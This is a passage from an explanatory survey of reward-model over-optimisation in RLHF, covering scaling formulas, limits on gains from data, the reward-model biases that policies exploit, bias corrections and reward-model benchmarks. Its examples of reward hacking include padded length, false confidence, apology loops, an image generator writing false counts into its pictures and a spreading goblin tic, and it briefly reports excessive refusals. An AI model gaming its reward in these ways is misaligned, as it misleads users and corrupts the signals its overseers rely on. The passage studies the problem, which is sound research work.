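| 150 | 4.02 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Six samples give almost three-quarters of the maximum gain. The curve is nearly flat around its peak, so a developer who stopped at 20 samples would lose little. The gain would fall to zero at 16 nats, which would take about 24 million samples per prompt to reach.

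For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log *d* − β. Setting it to zero gives

$$d^{*}=e^{\alpha/\beta-1},\qquad \mathrm{KL}^{*}=e^{2\alpha/\beta-2},\qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d^{*})=\beta\,e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$$

The KL divergence at which true quality peaks depends exponentially on 1/β, so a small improvement in the proxy can move the peak a long way. With α = 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 to 20 nats and raises the maximum gain from 1.4 to 1.8. The decline after the peak is also gentler than in best-of-n. At twice the KL divergence of the peak, a policy trained by reinforcement learning would keep 92% of its maximum gain, compared with 83% for best-of-n, whatever the values of α and β.

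A formula with two adjustable numbers can fit many curves after the fact, so predicting new data is a better test. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to *n* = 1,000 (about 6 nats). They then ran the experiment up to *n* = 60,000 (about 10 nats), and the formula predicted the new data well. The evidence for the reinforcement-learning formula is weaker. They tested it by fitting the early part of each curve and predicting the rest, but they had already seen the rest when they chose the formula. The formula also can't be right near the start of training, where its slope becomes infinite. Replacing log *d* with log(1 + *d*) fixes this problem, but that version made substantially worse predictions at large distances.

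No satisfactory formula was found for the proxy reward itself. It looked roughly linear in *d*, but a linear fit predicted it poorly.

### Comparing the two methods

Reinforcement learning reached a far higher KL divergence than best-of-n, both by the time it matched the same gold reward and before the gold reward began to fall. In best-of-n, the divergence grows only with the logarithm of *n*. In PPO, it accumulates over many updates and, without a penalty, grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. A policy can also drift in ways that increase the divergence without affecting either reward. Gao and colleagues therefore warn against using KL divergence to compare how hard different methods have optimised.

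Even for best-of-n alone, the usual formula gives only an upper limit on the divergence. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives the example of a model that has only two possible answers and produces each half the time. Drawing more samples can at most make the better answer certain, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula's value grows without limit as *n* increases.

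PPO and best-of-n look more alike when plotted against proxy reward. PPO had a larger gap between proxy and gold reward early on, but later reached a higher peak gold reward. Similarly, Stiennon and colleagues had found that when PPO and best-of-n policies had the same average proxy reward, human labellers judged their summaries to be about equally good, even though the PPO policies had moved further from the starting point.

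### What moves the peak

Larger proxy reward models were harder to exploit. With a 1.2-billion-parameter policy and 90,000 comparisons, β fell smoothly and roughly logarithmically as the reward model grew. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same α for every proxy, so the benefit of a larger reward model came entirely from its lower β. Under the formula, all the policies gained quality at the same initial rate, but those with larger reward models could be optimised further before quality began to decline.

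Reward models of every size also improved with more data once they had more than about 2,000 comparisons, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Below that, they did little better than chance on held-out pairs, and optimising against them achieved little. Four passes through a dataset gave the same gold reward as one pass, while one pass through four times as much data gave a substantially higher one. The researchers couldn't find as clean a relationship between α, β and the amount of data as they had for model size.

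They also found weak evidence that two proxies with the same loss on held-out comparisons are equally robust to best-of-n sampling, whether they reached that loss through a larger network or more data. If this held generally, developers could estimate a proxy's robustness before optimising against it. But the experiments measured loss on responses by the starting policy, and the proxies all had the same architecture and source of labels.

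"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started with better answers and gained less from optimisation, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold rewards was almost the same. This was surprising, because a more capable policy might be expected to find a reward model's errors sooner. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and both models are small by current standards.

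The result on the KL penalty fits standard practice least well. When Gao and colleagues added the penalty, the policy stayed at a shorter KL distance from its starting point, but the gold reward at any given distance was no higher. The penalty acted like *early stopping*, which means ending training sooner. It also raised the proxy reward at a given distance, which widened the gap between the two scores. They caution that this result could depend heavily on the training settings. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert gives the opposite rule, that a higher penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given KL distance. Gao and colleagues measured the effect directly in 2022, but only for one type of task and one set of PPO settings, so their result may not hold for other training runs.

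### How far the gold reward can stand in for people

The smooth curves are averages over many prompts, and single prompts are much more erratic. Gao and colleagues give an example in which the prompt is a riddle: "What is full of holes but still holds water?" They drew responses from a 1.2-billion-parameter policy and picked the best using a proxy with 12 million parameters:

| Samples drawn (*n*) | Chosen answer | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
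|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The tornado is a small example of over-optimisation, since the proxy reward rises sharply while the gold reward falls. But the gold model also scores the pothole above the correct answer, the sponge. So the gold reward measures true quality only by definition. It has errors of its own, and in an experiment of this kind, a policy that exploits them counts as having improved.

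Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. The experiment captures the mismatch between a proxy and its labels, but not the mismatch between the labels and what people actually want. They also warn that the results might not carry over to real settings, for example because reward models resemble one another. The gold and proxy models here had the same architecture, and it may be easier for a proxy to imitate a similar network than to imitate people. The gold labels were also perfectly consistent, which human labels never are. But the experiments with people described above show the same rise and fall, so the basic shape is not a product of the artificial setup, though its exact formulas might be.

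Another reason not to extend the curves too far is that the models of 2022 were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. Gao and colleagues thought their formulas might break down for models that could.

The method has nonetheless become standard. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) describes comparing average proxy and gold rewards on held-out prompts as the usual way to study the problem, but argues that averages hide disagreements among the highest-scoring responses, which influence training most. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) applies gold ratings to language-model judges, as discussed in a later section.

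A flawed proxy does not always make true quality rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out, for example, that a constant error in the scores does no harm. Quality can also fall from the start, or fall and then recover. The outcome depends on whether the errors favour the responses that optimisation selects.

### How much improvement can the data support?

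The 2022 experiments left open how the possible gain depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose an answer. If a reward model learns from *M* comparisons and the policy may move up to *K* nats from the reference policy, the largest achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}$$

How much a policy can improve is limited by how far it may move or how much data it has, whichever is smaller. Increasing only the larger one doesn't help.

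Their argument uses a simplified world. There is a large stock of possible responses, and each has a true reward drawn independently from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes some fraction *p* of the responses relevant. This fraction represents overlap between prompts, or how much a comparison collected for one prompt reveals about the answers to another. The developer chooses which pairs to compare without knowing the rewards. Under these assumptions, no policy can gain more than

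$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

over the average response. The proof derives a separate limit from each budget.

The limit from *K* comes from a general inequality about probability distributions. If a policy has moved *K* nats from a reference policy that chooses without regard to reward, then for any positive number *t*, its average gain is at most

$$\frac{K}{t}+\frac{t\sigma^{2}}{2}$$

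The inequality holds for every *t*, so the tightest limit comes from the *t* that minimises the expression, *t* = √(2*K*)/σ, which gives a limit of σ√(2*K*). Intuitively, moving *K* nats is enough to concentrate on about one response in *e*^*K*, and even the best responses on a bell curve aren't very far above the average. The limit is 2.8 standard deviations with 4 nats and only 5.7 with 16.

The limit from *M* comes from counting the responses in the dataset. Each comparison involves two responses, so *M* comparisons can provide information about at most 2*M* responses. On average, at most 2*pM* of these are relevant to a given prompt. The developer has no reason to expect a response outside the dataset to be better than average, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of about 2*pM* draws from a bell curve. The expected maximum of many draws grows only with the square root of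 the logarithm of their number, which gives the limit σ√(2 log(1 + 2*pM*)).

Aouad and colleagues also show that a developer can achieve a gain within a factor of √2 of this limit as both budgets grow large. The developer chooses about √(2*M*) responses and compares every pair, which takes at most *M* comparisons and reveals their complete ranking. When a prompt arrives, the developer randomly draws about *e*^*K* of the chosen responses that are relevant to it, or takes all of them if there are fewer, and gives the highest-ranked one. The gain grows at the same rate when the labels contain random errors that follow the Bradley-Terry model, though the guaranteed gain can be smaller.

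### Testing the limit on data

The researchers tested the formula by using the gold-reward method with more recent models. They took 1,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations, sampled 600 responses to each, and paired the responses to make 300,000 comparisons. A public reward model with 70 billion parameters, Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, labelled the comparisons. The researchers then trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on datasets ranging from 600 comparisons on two prompts to the full set.

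They then drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. For each proxy, they found the value of *n* at which best-of-n gave the highest average gold reward, and recorded the gain at that peak. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √log *M* explained 99.2% of the variation in the peaks, compared with 80% for √*M* and 57% for *M*. So the benefit of extra data grew much more slowly than the square root of *M*.

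The experiment is weaker evidence for the exact form. For the same proxy, log *M* explained 99.0% of the variation, too close to the figure for √log *M* to favour either. Log *M* only roughly doubles between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and over such a short range √log *M* is almost a linear function of log *M*. For the two larger proxies, √log *M* fit significantly better when the labels had no errors. Aouad and colleagues also added noise to the labels, so that 33.6% of them differed from the gold model's true ranking. The fits then explained about 95% or 96% of the variation, and log *M* fit very slightly better for the smallest proxy.

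The results were much the same when they replaced best-of-n with *exponential tilting*, which reweights the sampled responses by the formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty. But this method still selects from a fixed pool. They trained no policies by reinforcement learning and collected no human labels. On the four prompts they examined, the reward distributions had a longer tail of bad responses than of good ones, so they were not exactly bell-shaped.

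Further gains from data therefore become very expensive near the ceiling. Suppose prompts overlap completely (*p* = 1) and the KL budget is large enough not to matter. Going from 300,000 comparisons to 3 million raises log *M* from 12.6 to 14.9, and its square root by about 9%. (The exact upper limit, which uses 2*M* instead of *M*, rises by 8%.) At the typical human-data prices that Lambert reports, this tenfold increase would cost millions of dollars.

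With less overlap, the limit is lower but rises faster. If only one response in a thousand is relevant to a given prompt, the same tenfold increase raises the limit by 17%, from 3.6 standard deviations to 4.2. These percentages come from the theory. The curves fitted to the experiment include a constant that the theory lacks, so they give different figures. On the fitted √log *M* curve, going from 300,000 to 3 million comparisons would add about 30% as much improvement as going from 600 to 300,000.

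### A ceiling and a decline

In both the 2022 curves and the 2026 law, the initial gain grows like the square root of the KL divergence. Once the policy has moved further, the gold reward falls in the 2022 formulas but levels off in the 2026 law, however large *K* becomes.

Gao and colleagues measured what happens to a policy as it is optimised further against one proxy, while Aouad and colleagues calculated the most that any policy could gain from a given amount of data. A policy allowed to move up to 50 nats can move less, so raising the limit can never lower the best possible result.

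The proof also assumes a reward model that real developers don't have. Aouad and colleagues show that the gain is achievable with a proxy that scores each response at its expected true reward, given all the comparisons. If the data contain nothing about a response, it gets an average score. With such a proxy, the expected proxy reward of any policy equals its expected gold reward, so one can't rise while the other falls. A trained network has no such guarantee. It may give a very high score to a response unlike anything in its data, and optimisation will find that response. A later section covers why this happens and whether it must.

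Aouad and colleagues recommend increasing the KL budget in proportion to log(*pM*), since a smaller budget wastes data and a larger one risks over-optimisation. This rule can be used to adjust a budget that already works, but not to choose one in the first place. With 300,000 comparisons and complete overlap, their construction uses up to about 6.7 nats, while their upper limit keeps rising until 13.3. In best-of-n sampling, these budgets correspond to drawing about 2,100 and 1.6 million responses, respectively.

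## Which errors in reward models do policies exploit?

Most of the errors that policies exploit begin as correlations in the comparison data. Annotators often choose the longer of two answers, partly because longer answers tend to contain more useful detail. But the data doesn't include annotators' reasons, so the reward model may learn to reward length itself. Reinforcement learning then makes answers longer, whether or not the extra words are useful. The same can happen with any feature that tends to accompany good answers, such as a confident tone or a tidy list.

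Even a mild preference can change a policy a great deal. Suppose that when two answers differ by 100 tokens and are otherwise equally good, annotators choose the longer one 62% of the time. The Bradley-Terry loss turns this into a bonus of about 0.5 points per 100 tokens, or 0.005 per token. Suppose also that the lengths of the reference policy's answers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation *s* of 60 tokens. The optimal policy under a KL penalty multiplies each answer's probability by exp(reward/β). If the reward rises by *c* for each extra token, this moves the whole bell curve to the right without changing its width, and the average length increases by

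$$\frac{s^{2}c}{\beta}$$

With β = 0.1, the increase is 60² × 0.005 / 0.1 = 180 tokens, or three standard deviations. Only about one in 740 of the reference policy's answers is longer than the new average. The annotators may never have compared answers that long, and their mild preference for more detail might not hold at that length.

### Length

Researchers noticed early on that RLHF made answers longer, but mostly dismissed this as a side effect of PPO. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues measured how much of the reward improvement came from length alone. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three preference datasets. WebGPT contains people's choices between long answers to general questions, Stack uses upvotes on technical questions, and RLCD contains machine-generated preferences about conversations with an assistant.

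One study sorted answers from before and after PPO into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the rewards within each bin. If PPO had improved the answers in ways other than length, a 150-token answer from after training should score higher than one of the same length from before it.

| Dataset | Average tokens before PPO | Average tokens after PPO | Total reward gain | Gain at equal length | Share not due to length |
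|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2% |
| Stack | 203 | 257 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53% |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27% |

On WebGPT, almost all the gain came from longer answers. Answers to the Stack questions were already close to the length limit, so there was less to gain from lengthening them. The WebGPT and Stack figures are rough because few answers from before and after training fell into the same length bins. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, the shares were 15%, 57% and 19%.

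Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that considered only length and gave the highest reward to answers of a chosen length, such as 156 tokens for WebGPT. Simulated annotators, built from OpenAI's language models, compared the trained policies' answers with the starting model's. Policies trained on the formula won 56% of these comparisons on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. Policies trained on the learned reward models won 58%, 58% and 63%.

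The simulated annotators may have favoured long answers, but this can't fully explain the results. Picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48% of comparisons on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD, even though those answers were longer than those from the policies trained on the formula. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty helped by discouraging repetitive padding, so the policy had to lengthen its answers with descriptive text. Without the penalty, the formula's win rates fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD.

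The preference for length was much weaker in the data than in the reward models. The longer answer had won 56% of the comparisons in WebGPT, 60% in Stack and 63% in RLCD. Yet when the reward models scored eight answers to the same prompt, the average correlation between score and length was 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 respectively. How the models learned helps to explain the difference. Throughout training, they gave the two answers in most comparisons nearly the same score. The comparisons they did learn to predict confidently were mostly ones that the longer answer had won, and most of their confident mistakes were on comparisons that the shorter answer had won.

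Developers have since filtered their data to remove this bias, and some have overcorrected. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five public reward models, four of them recent and near the top of the benchmarks. The test used school maths problems, each with a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length, and a wordier version of the correct answer. The shorter correct answers averaged 171 words and the wordier versions 477. Length should make no difference to how often a reward model scores the correct answer above the wrong one.

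Answer length made a difference for all five reward models. The oldest, from 2023, did no better than chance when the answers were of similar length, but usually scored the correct answer higher when it was wordy. Several newer models had the opposite fault, and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a wordy correct one. A policy trained on one of these newer models could learn to leave out steps that a student needs.

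The direction of the bias can also depend on the task. One of the newer models, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, penalised wordiness on the maths problems. But across RewardBench 2, which also covers chat and safety, its scores rose with length (correlation 0.27). A single length adjustment applied to every prompt would therefore correct some scores and worsen others.

### Formatting, confidence and stock phrases

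RM-Bench, a test for reward models, includes pairs in which the worse answer is longer or has more attractive markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) reports that the top-ranked model picked the better answer 89% of the time when style favoured it, 75% when the styles matched, and 47%, slightly below chance, when style favoured the worse answer. These pairs combine length with formatting, so they don't show how much markdown matters by itself.

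Some reward models give higher scores to answers with features that people are unlikely to check for. Lamparth and colleagues describe an audit by another team, which rewrote answers to add one feature at a time while keeping their length the same. For the Skywork model, 10 of the 17 features tested raised the reward even though a strong language model rated the answers as worse. These included triple spaces between words, invented supporting details, and a made-up quotation from a named official. The auditors caution that a policy trained on the reward model won't necessarily learn to use all these features, because it can learn only those it sometimes produces during training.

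Reward models show a more consistent bias towards answers that sound confident. Fein and colleagues gave the models pairs of answers that were identical except that one began, "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". When the answer was wrong, the hedged version should have scored higher because it warns the reader, but all five models favoured the direct version. When the researchers added the hedge to correct answers, the models' accuracy in choosing them over wrong answers fell by an average of 22.6%.

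This bias probably comes partly from people. Lamparth and colleagues cite studies in which human raters marked down expressions of uncertainty and noticed fewer factual errors in assertive answers. A policy can raise its score by sounding certain without learning anything new, and the confident tone makes its mistakes harder for readers to spot. Agreeing with the user can also raise the score, as a later section explains.

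Policies can also exploit a reward model's preference for stock phrases. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy learned to exploit this and kept apologising until training collapsed. Apologies belong in some good answers, such as polite refusals of dangerous requests, which may be why the reward model overvalued them. This is a single illustrative case, so it is little evidence of how common such collapses are.

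Reward models also score answers differently depending on which language model's writing they resemble. For each of ten language models, Fein and colleagues measured how much more likely it was than the others to write a given answer, and compared this with the answer's reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models. A reward model may therefore favour a policy whose style was common in the reward model's training data, even if the content is no better.

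### Pictures that fool their scorers

Image generators also exploit learned scorers. In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Black, Janner and colleagues trained diffusion models, which make a picture by starting with random noise and removing it in steps. They treated each step as a choice and rewarded the finished picture, which let them train the generator on almost any score using a version of PPO's clipped updates.

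One network that scores images was trained on 176,000 human ratings from 1 to 10. The highest-rated images were mostly artwork, so a generator can score well by making its pictures look more like artwork, even if the user wanted an ordinary photograph.

Another score measured whether a picture matched its prompt. LLaVA, a model that can put images into words, described the picture, and a program measured how similar the description was to the prompt. When prompts asked for a certain number of animals, the generator learned to write the number in the picture instead of drawing that many animals. LLaVA used the writing as evidence of what the picture contained. This usually works because captions and signs in ordinary pictures tend to be accurate, but the generator had learned to write false ones.

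Newer image generators have similar problems. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) describes training Stable Diffusion 3 on PickScore, a scorer trained on people's choices between images. The pictures scored higher on aesthetics, but their image quality declined. A reward for rendering text accurately improved the text but made the pictures less attractive.

### OpenAI's goblins

A stranger example comes from ChatGPT, a deployed product. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began checking its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked the company to include those words. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The words usually appeared in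 metaphors, and the increases did not seem especially alarming.

The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found a pattern. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one option, Nerdy, accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". Nerdy responses therefore averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other ChatGPT responses. This was partly because its instructions were to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world.

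The rest came from training. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with other outputs for the same task. A reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it gave higher scores to the outputs with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. OpenAI doesn't explain how it built this reward, so the case may not involve a model of human comparisons. But the fault resembles the others in this section, because the reward gave extra credit for goblin metaphors, which are one way to be playful.

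Most of the mentions came from Nerdy responses, and OpenAI applied the reward only when the model was using the Nerdy instructions. Yet as creature words became more common in those responses during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in responses without the instructions. OpenAI concludes that the habit probably transferred from the Nerdy training. Both kinds of response come from the same network, so an update that changes one can easily change the other. The parallel rise supports OpenAI's conclusion, although repeating the training without the reward would provide stronger evidence.

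The habit also got into the training data for later models. Developers often use a model's own responses as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and OpenAI found many containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. A model trained on these examples would use the words more often, and its responses could then become examples for the next model. OpenAI also found the words "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon", but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

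OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward, and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. OpenAI never offered the Nerdy personality with GPT-5.5, yet the model mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had without that personality. Employees noticed the habit immediately in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction there to suppress it.

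The mentions of goblins were mostly harmless, and they were easy to count once someone thought to look for them. They had not caused a drop in any evaluation or a visible jump in the training measurements. A tendency to sound slightly too certain could spread in the same way and would be much harder to notice, because it can't be found by searching for a single word.

### Correcting one bias at a time

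When developers find a bias, they can try to remove it from the data, the reward model or the reward. Singhal and colleagues first tried the data, discarding comparisons until longer and shorter answers won equally often. This worked well on Stack, where the new policy's answers averaged 148 tokens instead of 257 and the simulated annotators preferred them 57% of the time. But on WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On RLCD, the correlation between length and reward hardly changed, and the new policy's answers won only 44% of comparisons with the old one's.

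Fein and colleagues edited the reward model's internal calculations instead. They ran it on pairs of texts that differed mainly in the unwanted feature, such as the same answer with and without a hedge. They averaged the network's internal numbers for each group and subtracted one average from the other. The result, scaled to length 1, is a direction *p* that roughly represents the feature. When the model scores a new answer, whose internal numbers are *h*, the correction removes the part of *h* that lies along *p*:

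$$h' = h-(p\cdot h)\,p$$

The last layer then computes the score from *h*′. In the oldest model, this reduced the correlation between length and reward on RewardBench 2 from 0.61 to 0.07. After the correction for hedging, reward models still scored direct answers above hedged ones where they could already identify the right answer, but began to score hedged answers higher where they were wrong. Applying the corrections for length, hedging and answer position together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only from 70.1% to 69.3%. But the method could not stop reward models from favouring agreement with users' mistakes without side effects, such as weakening their preference for agreeing with users who were right.

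These tests examined the reward models, and used them at most to pick the best of 64 responses. Lamparth and colleagues tested what happens when a policy trains on a corrected reward. They used GRPO to train a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, with the Skywork model supplying the reward, and subtracted a penalty for length:

$$\text{reward}=r(x,y)-\lambda\times\frac{\text{number of tokens}}{100}$$

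They trained four policies for 600 steps at each of three values of λ (0, 4 and 8), using different random seeds. They then tested the policies on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects, and on TriviaQA, which asks trivia questions without giving options. The policies also had to state how likely each of their trivia answers was to be right.

| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
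|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |

The penalty shortened the answers, and the multiple-choice scores did not reveal a problem. But the policies became worse at trivia and slightly more confident. The calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, rose from 0.25 to 0.41. Stated confidence also became a poorer guide to which answers were right. Without the penalty (λ = 0), accuracy and confidence stayed almost the same, so the penalty caused these changes. Sycophancy did not clearly change.

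Lamparth and colleagues call this *reward bias substitution*, meaning that removing one bias from the reward leads the policy to exploit another. They reason that a length penalty discourages hedges, because hedges take up tokens, and that reward models already favour confident answers. This fits the evidence, but they did not measure whether the reward for confidence drove the change. Stated confidence rose by only 4 points while accuracy fell by 15, so the gap between them grew mostly because more answers were wrong. The penalty may have harmed accuracy in some other way. The experiment also used just one policy model, one reward model and one set of training prompts, and the accuracy at λ = 8 is uncertain (95% interval 29% to 52%).

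Another team found a different side effect when it tested a similar penalty with PPO on three other language models. Answer quality still declined late in training, and the remaining problem appeared to be excessive refusals. The team gave examples of these refusals but did not compare how often they occurred with and without the penalty.

A length penalty can also do harm, because longer answers sometimes deserve their higher reward. Lamparth and colleagues cite research that separated the amount of information in an answer from its length, and found that part of the correlation between length and reward reflected real content. In another study they cite, two ways of removing length bias more than doubled the reward model's failure rate on prompts for which people wanted the longer answer. A plausible example is a request for a full recipe, where a penalty that counts tokens would penalise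 the list of ingredients as much as padding of the same length.

### Why ordinary tests can miss the side effects

The formula at the start of this section extends to several features at once. Rewarding one feature also moves any other feature that varies with it in the reference policy's answers. If *c*ₖ is the reward per unit of feature *k*, and Σⱼₖ is the covariance of features *j* and *k*, the average of feature *j* moves by

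$$\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_k \Sigma_{jk}\,c_k$$

Suppose a reward model gives one point for each standard deviation of length, confidence and true quality, and β is 1. A developer then removes the points for length. The table shows the results for two hypothetical reference policies. In policy A's answers, length has a correlation of −0.5 with confidence and 0.3 with quality, as it might if longer answers contained more hedges and more facts. In policy B's answers, these correlations are 0.5 and −0.3. Confidence and quality are uncorrelated in both.

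| | Change in length | Change in confidence | Change in true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, original reward | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| A, corrected reward | −0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B, original reward | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| B, corrected reward | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Changes are measured from the reference policy, in standard deviations. The correction doubles the gain in confidence for A and reduces the gain in quality, while for B it reduces the gain in confidence and improves quality. A test on a fixed set of answers would give the same result for both, because the reward model and the correction are the same.

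Lamparth and colleagues prove more generally that no score calculated from a fixed set of test answers can always distinguish a correction that works from one that moves the bias elsewhere or lowers quality, even if the test includes the true quality of every answer. Most reward-model benchmarks are tests of this kind. The proof assumes that the test answers come from a different source than the reference policy. If they come from the reference policy, a developer can reweight them to estimate what the trained policy will write, but the estimate becomes unreliable if training favours answers that the reference policy rarely gave.

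One published correction for length plots reward against length for answers to many prompts, fits a smooth curve, and subtracts the curve from the scores. Lamparth and colleagues tested it on five reward models, using each one to pick the best of 64 answers. Across all the prompts together, the average size of the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.32 to 0.04. But best-of-n sampling compares only answers to the same prompt, and the average size of the correlation within prompts rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. The chosen answers were slightly better for two reward models, slightly worse for two, and little different for the fifth.

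The internal correction from Fein and colleagues did better on the same test. It reduced the correlation within prompts for all five reward models and improved the chosen answers for four. For the fifth, the answers chosen after the correction won only 46% of comparisons with those chosen before it. The two papers share several authors, so a test by an unrelated team would be useful.

Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference training. None reported enough to establish that it had removed a bias without moving it elsewhere. True quality fell in at least one setting in five of them, though the evidence for two of these came from the new tests. Another twelve measured an improvement in the policy's answers but did not check enough other features.

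They recommend running best-of-n sampling or a short training run with the corrected reward, then measuring the length, confidence and sycophancy of the resulting answers as well as their quality. Developers should repeat this with at least two different reference policies. The test still covers only the features that someone has thought to measure, and few people would have thought to measure mentions of goblins before November 2025.

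## Can exploitation be predicted before training?

If developers knew which reward model errors a policy would exploit, they could correct them before training. To predict exploitation, they usually rely on benchmarks that test the reward model by itself. More recent methods also examine the starting policy.

### What a benchmark score predicts

A reward-model benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with answers that its makers have sorted into better and worse. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real chatbot users. Most prompts come with one good answer and three bad ones. The reward model gets a point only if it rates the good answer highest, so guessing would score 25%. The questions test factual accuracy, maths, safety, staying on topic, and following precise instructions such as answering without the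 letter u.

A further 102 prompts, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", have several equally good answers. The reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, with a wider gap between right and wrong answers than among the right ones. Otherwise, training might teach a policy to say "red" every time.

Malik and colleagues then had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers to questions from seven standard tests. The models' benchmark scores correlated strongly (0.87) with how good the chosen answers were.

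With PPO, the link was much weaker. Malik and colleagues trained the same policy separately with each of 17 of the reward models. The worst reward models produced worse policies, but most of those scoring between 49.8% and 68.5% on the benchmark worked about equally well, raising the policy's average on nine tests from 54.1 to around 60. These figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they don't show how soon each policy began to decline.

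Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely helped when used in PPO. They had been built from a different base model than the policy, or trained on different prompts from those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the recipe of a top-ranked reward model to their own starting model instead of downloading the reward model itself.

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reports only a weak positive link between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy trained on it, and *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found a negative link among the top models on the original RewardBench. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a policy trained on a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised its score mainly by writing longer answers, while answer length stayed steadier with a 72-billion-parameter reward model. In that study, vulnerability to this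 kind of exploitation affected the results more than RewardBench scores did.

### Designing a better test

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, looked for a benchmark that would reveal over-optimisation. They used maths problems because people can agree on which answers are right. For each of 14 public reward models, they ran best-of-n sampling with up to 1,024 draws and fitted Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula to the results. If *f* is the curve for true reward, *g* is the curve for proxy reward, and *x* is the square root of the KL divergence, their measure of over-optimisation is

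$$\gamma=\frac{\int_0^k |f(x)-g(x)|\,dx}{\int_0^k f(x)\,dx}$$

where *k* is the largest distance tested. If the curves coincide, γ is zero. It grows as they separate. Reward models with a lower γ tended to produce better policies under PPO, and γ explained more than 70% of the variation in the results.

Measuring γ for one reward model takes over 500,000 scored responses, so Kim and colleagues tried 16 cheaper designs for a fixed test. This table shows how much of the variation in γ some of them explained, with correctness as the true reward and a 7-billion-parameter maths model as the policy:

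| Correct answers | Wrong answers | Variation in γ explained |
|---|---|---|
| One written by a person | One from GPT-4 before RLHF | 3% |
| The same solution, rewritten by GPT-4o | One from GPT-4 before RLHF | 18% |
| The same solution, rewritten by GPT-4o | Three versions of one GPT-4o answer, in different styles | 21% |
| The same solution, rewritten by GPT-4o | One from a randomly chosen model | 82% |
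| The same solution, rewritten by GPT-4o | Three from randomly chosen models | 92% |
| Three from randomly chosen models | Three from randomly chosen models | 94% |

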